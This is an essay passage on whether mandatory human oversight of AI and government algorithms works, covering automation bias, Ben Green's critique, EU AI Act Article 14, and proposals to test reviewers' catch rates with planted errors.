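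Patrick Hall of George Washington University warns that the time figures companies report can leave out human verification. An AI agent might prepare loan documents in three minutes that a person then spends 11 hours verifying. A company that wants to promote the agent has a reason to report only the three minutes. Hall also expects companies to cut reviewers to save money. An outsider should therefore ask for the total time, including verification, and compare the number of reviewers with the amount of work.

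Public anti-fraud bodies have a similar gap between advice and reported practice. Gavin Ugale (2026) heads the Program Integrity Alliance, a US non-profit that works on public spending. In an article on federal agencies' anti-fraud work for a government accountants' journal, Ugale argues that relying too much on an AI's risk score is a predictable result of making decisions under pressure. Ugale therefore recommends that pilots and audits examine how staff use a tool as well as how accurate the model is, but the recommendation is not evidence that agencies already do this.

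### Whether mandatory oversight protects anyone

A rule that requires human oversight could do harm by making a poor tool look safe if organisations do not measure their reviews. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds that the evidence suggests they cannot. Requiring oversight gives governments false confidence to adopt flawed tools and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

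Johannes Walter, a researcher at Germany's ZEW economics institute, told the IAPP, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is watching it.

Much of the evidence on automation bias supports Green's premise, but it does not show that oversight must always fail. How well people oversee a tool depends partly on conditions an organisation can change, such as training, which made Bahner's students more alert to an aid's misses.

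One reply to Green is to require evidence that oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement means nothing if nobody assesses whether the measures work. Green's own proposal also calls for evidence. Government agencies would have to justify using an algorithm and show that their planned oversight has empirical support, then get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

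A regulator could ask for catch rates before a tool goes live and every quarter afterwards. If analysts caught only 23 of 100 planted misses, the regulator could refuse to count their review as a safeguard until the rate improved. The test should also include false alarms, because Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a rule aimed only at automation bias may encourage people to reject good output.

This approach works best when there is a right answer, such as whether an invoice total matches the ledger. A manager cannot plant a known error if people disagree about what counts as one. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. An AI system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the system's provider treats as the minimum for fairness. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination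 law may use a different standard from either.

Testing also leaves part of Green's objection unanswered. An agency could show that its staff catch nearly all of a tool's mistakes without showing that it should be scoring benefit claimants for fraud at all.
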